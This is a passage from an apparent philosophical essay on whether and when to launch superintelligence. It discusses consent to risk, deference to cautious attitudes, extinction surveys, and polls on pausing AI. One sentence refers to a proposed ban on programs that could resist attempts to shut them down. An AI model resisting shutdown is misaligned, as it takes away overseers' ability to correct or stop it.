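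Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply to Pettigrew in the same issue of *The Monist*. They think a simpler explanation of why the lead climber should turn back is that she should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation also fits other cases better. If a patient agrees to a risky operation that will probably help her, the surgeon may go ahead without knowing how cautious the patient is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not insist that there is such a duty, but if it explains our reaction to the climbers, that reaction gives us no reason to defer to the most cautious.

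Deference is especially hard to apply to people who do not exist yet. In another of their examples, a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a fairly satisfying life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

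A launch could create the same problem on a vast scale. People raised in a world transformed by superintelligence might be glad someone took the risk, while people raised in a cautious world might be glad nobody did. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future* that philosophers have no satisfactory principle for combining people's attitudes to risk when a choice affects who will exist.

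Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that hastening extinction is a good way to avoid a miserable future. It would be better to make a tolerable future more likely, for example by working against permanent tyranny. A peaceful end would require everyone to stop having children, which is very unlikely. Someone who wanted extinction would therefore have to use means such as war or reckless AI development, which could leave survivors in the misery that extinction was meant to prevent. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that a theory like Buchak's can weaken the case for waiting to learn more, so deferring to the cautious would not always support a delay.

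### Consent when waiting also costs lives

A duty not to impose serious risks on people without their consent seems to forbid launching superintelligence, since billions of people have not agreed to it. But Bostrom points out that the old and the gravely ill, who have very little time left, have not agreed to wait either.

The interests of people with few years left can conflict sharply with those of the young. In the earlier example from Bostrom's timing model, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years, while someone with 8 years left should want to launch at once. No date suits everyone, so if each person could veto both launching and waiting, neither would be allowed.

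However, waiting lets a dying woman who objects to it die of her disease, while a launch that goes wrong kills people who would otherwise have lived, including those who objected to launching. Most of us think that killing is worse than failing to save. The dying woman may take an experimental drug that endangers only herself, but not one that could start a plague, even if it is her only hope. Bostrom's heart patient can consent to surgery because the life at risk is his own.

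This distinction is less clear if a government uses force to stop a company from building the machine, because the government is then preventing a rescue. But we may prevent a rescue that endangers bystanders. The police may stop a man from driving his injured friend to hospital through a crowd at a hundred miles an hour, though they ought to call her an ambulance. Similarly, people who insist on waiting should do more to help the old and the sick in safer ways, such as paying for medical research.

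The greater the risk of irreversible harm, the wider the agreement to take it should be. This rule is more reasonable than requiring everyone's consent for every risk, because children and future people cannot consent, and no government waits for unanimous agreement before it builds a power station. Haggstrom's demand for a solid majority of the world's people is one version of this rule, and it makes public opinion important.

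### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then compared the difference between the first and second outcomes with the difference between the second and third. Someone finds extinction "uniquely bad" if she thinks the latter difference is greater.

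Other participants were randomly assigned to read one of four different versions. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In the second, it left people unable to have children. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, participants read that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, leaving out people who ranked the outcomes differently.

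| Version | British adults (1,251 people) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who read the plain version think mainly about the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. This is plausible, because the percentage rose when fewer people died or when the question mentioned the future.

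The version with the very good future is harder to interpret because it was also the only version in which participants read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture "will be lost forever". Some participants may have been moved by the loss of culture and others by the loss of so much happiness, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Another version could separate them by mentioning the loss of culture without promising a better future.

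There is little evidence from outside rich Western countries. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 143 people in China and found that 70 per cent thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 9 per cent good, and the rest neither. The figures for 185 Americans were almost the same. The Chinese sample was small and came from an online panel, so this similarity is only suggestive. One of the reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad was that it would destroy all human progress, which suggests many of them care about more than the deaths.

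The median American in this study put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent. These answers are about how people rank society's priorities, not how much risk they would accept. Someone can think that hospitals should be funded before extinction prevention and still want to forbid a company to risk her life.

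### What people want from AI

Surveys about AI usually find more support for caution than for speed, but the margin depends on the question. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States whether AI was already advanced enough and developers should pause, or whether developers should continue because more powerful models would bring great benefits. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45 and 51 per cent in each country preferred a pause, and between 31 and 40 per cent preferred to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American split as 48 to 31 per cent, with 22 per cent undecided.

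Americans sounded more decided when Data for Progress, another polling firm, asked likely voters that month about a proposed law to pause advanced AI until there were rules for it and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the law and 25 per cent opposed it. The ban would cover programs that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down, and such a program is easier to oppose than one that might cure cancer. A poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.

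We should also be careful with campaigners' descriptions of their results. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), its summary of the survey, says that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and that 5 per cent supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The survey does not show this, because some of those who did not choose the present course may have been unsure.

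Pollsters seem not to have asked whether it would be acceptable for kind and conscious machines to replace humanity peacefully. The nearest evidence is a poll reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), in which about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Probably few of them would welcome Shiller's proposal, though people who fear hostile machines might feel differently about kind ones.

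### What a majority can settle

The six countries in the Public First poll contain only about 8 per cent of the world's people. Even a worldwide poll would not amount to consent, because people often answer such questions without much thought. In the American experiment by Schubert and colleagues, a few extra sentences raised the proportion of participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 19 to 67 per cent. Cremer and Kemp therefore want surveys to be followed by meetings where members of the public have time to deliberate.

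If people still refused the gamble after hearing the case for it, its supporters could no longer claim to be giving them what they want. Their refusal would be a serious objection to the gamble, even if they were mistaken about what would make them happiest. But we can't determine by vote whether a machine is safe or whether a culture is valuable for its own sake.

A majority cannot consent on behalf of a minority either. In a vote of all humanity, India and China would have more than a third of the votes, and the Amish about one in 20,000. If each people had a veto instead, the Amish could protect their way of life, but any small group could keep a cure for ageing from everyone else. As a partial solution for projects such as mines, the United Nations says governments should seek the consent of indigenous communities before approving a project on their land. If a community refuses, the company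 can dig somewhere else, but superintelligence would affect the Amish wherever it was launched.

Majorities also change. A later vote can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to launch, so a narrow majority is a much better reason to wait than to launch.
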